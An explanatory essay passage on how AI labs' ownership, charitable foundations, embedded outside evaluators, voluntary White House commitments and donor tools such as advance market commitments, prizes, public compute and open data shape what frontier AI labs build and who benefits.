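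The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, so personal greed does not explain the arrangement very well. At the offer price, their listed holdings were worth about $141 billion, which would make the pledge worth roughly $113 billion. The structure gives strong protection against impatient investors but much less against the founders' own mistakes. Founders who sincerely want to do good can still misjudge a danger, and outside shareholders have no vote that could correct them.

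Investors' votes are also only one source of commercial pressure. Anthropic's founders can ignore a fund manager who wants more coding revenue, but the company still has to pay its fixed compute bills.

### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI separated its business from its charity in October 2025. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of the for-profit company, and its board kept control of that company. When Delaware's attorney general cleared the change, she announced conditions that let a safety committee of the nonprofit stop a model's release and require the company's directors to consider only the mission on safety questions. A public official can therefore enforce some of OpenAI's promises, whereas only shareholders can sue Anthropic's directors over how they balance profit and purpose. OpenAI's conditions concern safety, though, and don't oblige it to keep a science team.

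OpenAI's foundation had holdings worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, which made it the largest US charity by assets, according to the New York Times report in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). About $140.2 billion of this was equity in OpenAI, and the rest was rights to further shares. The foundation had started the year with about $14 million on hand.

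The OpenAI Foundation has promised much more than it has paid. In October 2025 it pledged $25 billion for health and for AI resilience, which covers work such as making models safer and preparing for biological threats. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) notes that the pledge had no time frame. In March 2026 the foundation said it would invest at least $1 billion that year. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) compares this with $7.6 million of grants in 2024.

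The foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025. By early December 2026 it had approved $1 billion of grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars of that, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese article that draws partly on the New York Times. At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion pledge would take 25 years to fulfill.

One billion dollars is about 0.6% of the foundation's assets. US law requires private foundations to distribute about 5% of their investment assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion on assets of $167 billion, but the OpenAI Foundation isn't legally a private foundation. A slow start is also understandable, because shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell in large amounts, and a charity that hires its first specialists in the spring can't sensibly give away billions by the autumn. The excuse will be weaker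 once OpenAI's shares trade publicly.

The money also gives the foundation a conflict of interest. If delaying a model lowered OpenAI's value by 1%, the foundation would lose about $1.7 billion on paper, more than the minimum it planned to spend in 2026. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the foundation and the company, might reasonably conclude that the release should go ahead because a richer foundation could cure more diseases. Brian Mittendorf, who studies nonprofits at The Ohio State University, told WTOP News that people focus on the value of the stake, but that whether the product itself serves humanity is equally important.

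### Embedded evaluators

Even a lab controlled by its founder or owned by a charity has to worry about rivals. On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that labs admit outside evaluators, the industry coordinate the pace of development, and countries cooperate. He argued that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if labs used the time well, according to Moran (2026), *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*.

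Anthropic has carried out much of the first proposal. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models.

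METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices without permission. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing the redacted content. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

Evaluators used to test a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Apollo wants to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the argument is sound, because evaluators can't observe how a company supervises its internal agents by testing a model that is about to be released.

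Embedding outside evaluators in a lab makes carelessness harder to hide. It could also ease the race between labs, since an evaluator with access to several could confirm that each was keeping its safeguards without revealing its progress to the others. OpenAI has promised access similar to what Anthropic gave METR, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Unlike banks, which can't choose or dismiss their inspectors, Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, so an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to soften criticism. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic had since become more open. Anthropic's announcement is good evidence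 of progress, but METR's first critical report will be better evidence.

These evaluators look for dangers rather than checking whether work such as medicine is neglected, but they could help show whether it is being crowded out. Anthropic gives compute as an example of information too commercially sensitive to publish. METR could check what share of compute goes to safety, or to science and health, and publish the percentage without revealing the total.

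### A coordinated pace

The second proposal, a coordinated pace, is still mostly talk. Anthropic apparently won't pace development alone, but Hindustan Times reports that Amodei promised on the day of the listing to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that systems are safe. The two statements are compatible if the promise covers only models that Anthropic considers unsafe. In that case, the promise depends on Anthropic's own judgment, and nobody outside the company can enforce it.

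A binding agreement between labs would also face a legal problem. US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, because these usually harm customers. Labs would therefore want the government to organise or approve a common pace, but a foreign lab could still refuse to join. This is why the third proposal, cooperation between countries, matters to the second, though no lab can carry it out alone.

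### White House promises in 2023 and 2026

Governments can also ask labs to make the same promise at the same time. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic says it includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and courts can't enforce it, as NDTV Profit reported at the time. The main pressure to comply is the risk of embarrassment, which exists only if outsiders can tell who has broken a promise.

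In July 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and four other companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined later. The eighth commitment is the closest thing to a joint promise to protect beneficial applications. In it, the companies agreed to help meet "society's greatest challenges", such as climate change, early cancer detection and cyber threats.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The researchers searched what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 and gave each company a point for every indicator with enough evidence. Two researchers scored every item separately, agreed on about 76% and settled the rest with their colleagues.

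| Company | Score across all eight commitments |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Average of 16 companies | 53.3% |
| Apple, the lowest | 13.3% |

The eighth commitment had three indicators: supporting research on great challenges, training students and workers, and helping citizens understand AI. None of the 16 companies earned the third point. OpenAI, which missed only five indicators in total, earned the other two.

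Even the two points are weak evidence of priorities. A lab could get the research point either by publicising one cancer project or by giving half its compute to medicine. Wang and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the commitments caused companies to change anything. A company that did good work without documenting it got no credit.

All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which was in their commercial interest. No more than three met each of the five hardest indicators, which included having a programme to detect insider threats, something that costs money and attracts few customers. Wang and colleagues recommend commitments that define success exactly and let the public check it. For beneficial applications, such a commitment could require a minimum amount of compute each year and an outside audit, but the 2023 text contained no such requirements.

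### Paying for vaccines in advance

Donors can change a lab's choice without controlling its board. One way is an advance market commitment, a promise to buy a product that does not yet exist, at an agreed price, if someone makes one that works. This addresses low appropriability by paying the developer for some of the value that users can't afford to pay for. In the earlier example, a credible promise of more than $30 million extra for the malaria tool would lead the lab to choose it over the invoicing tool.

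The best-known commitment was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis and used to kill hundreds of thousands of young children a year. In 2007 Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion. Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries, aimed to obtain 200 million doses a year. A manufacturer that agreed to supply a share of those doses each year for ten years could reserve the same share of the money.

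GSK and Pfizer each offered 30 million doses a year in 2010, or 15% of the target, which entitled each to $225 million. The commitment added $3.50 per dose to a basic price of at most $3.50 until the $225 million ran out. At the maximum price, each company's sums over ten years would look like this:

| | Doses | Price per dose | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the extra payment | 64 million | $7.00 | $450 million |
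| After it runs out | 236 million | $3.50 | $825 million |
| Total | 300 million | $4.25 on average | $1,275 million |

The donors' commitment supplied less than a fifth of the revenue, and Gavi and the countries that received the vaccine paid the rest. The donors' money came early, when a company had to build factories, and in return the company accepted a low price for years afterwards.

In 2020 the economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder estimated that vaccines bought under the scheme had reached more than 150 million children and saved about 700,000 lives. Spending $1.5 billion to save 700,000 lives works out to about $2,100 per life, excluding the vaccines' basic price. That would be very good value if the commitment had saved all of those lives.

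The donors' commitment almost certainly didn't cause the pneumococcal vaccines to be developed. An earlier version had been on sale in rich countries since 2000, and improved versions were already in late trials when the donors made their promise. The commitment probably had more effect on how many doses the companies made and how soon poor countries got them. Médecins Sans Frontières complained that the scheme paid too much to two very profitable companies.

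Kremer and his colleagues offered one comparison as evidence that the commitment sped up coverage. In the countries Gavi helps, coverage caught up with the global rate almost five years faster than it did for a rotavirus vaccine that had no such commitment. The comparison is suggestive, but the two vaccines differed in other ways, and Kremer had long championed such commitments. If only a tenth of the lives saved depended on the commitment, the cost would be about $21,000 per life, still far less than rich countries routinely pay.

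An advance market commitment for AI would be harder to write than one for vaccines. Regulators already knew how to test a vaccine, while a donor who wanted a tutor for poor schools would first need an agreed measure of learning. The donor would also be more likely to pay for something that was coming anyway, because the next general model might meet the specification before anybody builds a special tool. In November 2025 Britain announced an advance market commitment of up to £100 million for AI hardware, under which the government would be the first customer for British companies' chips. That may help British chipmakers, but it doesn't pay a lab to build a neglected application.

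### Prizes, public compute and data

Funders can also use prizes to reward a result without prescribing how to achieve it. DARPA, the US military's research agency, finished its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Teams built systems that automatically find and repair security flaws in software. In the final, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real, previously unknown flaws. The winner received $4 million, and DARPA set aside another $1.4 million for using the tools in critical infrastructure.

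The teams had to release their systems for anyone to use, so a hospital software supplier can run one without a licence. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI supplied credits for their models, but universities and security companies did most of the building. The prize changed what those teams made but not what the frontier labs trained. Its weakness is that it pays once, but software needs maintenance as long as people use it.

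A prize can also be too small to matter to a lab, as the Navier–Stokes prize was to OpenAI, which evidently valued the problem's fame more than the money. A donor with little money might do better to make a neglected problem famous, with a clear test and a public ranking, than to offer a larger prize.

Public compute instead lets outsiders do work that the labs won't. Britain opened its Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol in July 2025, with 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips and a budget of £225 million (roughly $300 million). A university can use it to train a model for a disease that no lab finds profitable to work on. The budget is about 5% of what Anthropic spent on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. It is plenty for training a specialised protein model but not for competing with a frontier lab, and users still need staff and data.

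Grants can fund some of the data. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced more than $125 million for open scientific datasets (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026, *Public Data for Health*). One project will produce data on how the body absorbs and distributes small molecules, which could help chemists drop bad drug candidates sooner. The foundation says some valuable datasets may never exist because "no individual institution has enough incentive or capacity to fund them", a problem that more coding revenue can't solve.

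Anyone can use open data, including OpenAI, which sells a model for drug discovery, so the grants may improve the company's product as well as academic research. That isn't a reason to refuse them, but the foundation might be tempted to favour data that its own company can use. Another of the foundation's programmes, which gave $50 million to 163 American nonprofits, avoids this problem. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) says the nonprofits can choose any tool, or none. These grants average about $307,000 and will mostly change who benefits from existing AI.

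### What outside money can change

| Arrangement | What a frontier lab builds | Who can use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Advance market commitment | Could change it, if the promise is large and specific | Poorer users, if the contract caps the price |
| Prize | Little so far, except for famous problems | Everyone, if winners must release their work |
| Public compute | No direct change | Researchers who can build their own models |
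| Open data | May improve later models for a neglected subject | Anyone with the skill to use it |
| Free or subsidised access | No direct change | Approved users, for as long as the offer lasts |

The pneumococcal commitment averaged $150 million a year over ten years. A commitment of the same size would add about 0.2% to Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace. This seems very unlikely to change the next training run of a general model.

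But a donor doesn't have to pay for the whole model. Once a lab has trained one for its business customers, adapting it to a neglected use may take only a few engineers and several million dollars of compute. A promise of $150 million a year could easily make that worthwhile, even though the sum would be tiny relative to the lab's overall finances. The laboratory tests and clinical trials needed afterwards to show whether the result helps anyone would be harder to fund, and most of that money would have to go to organisations other than the lab.
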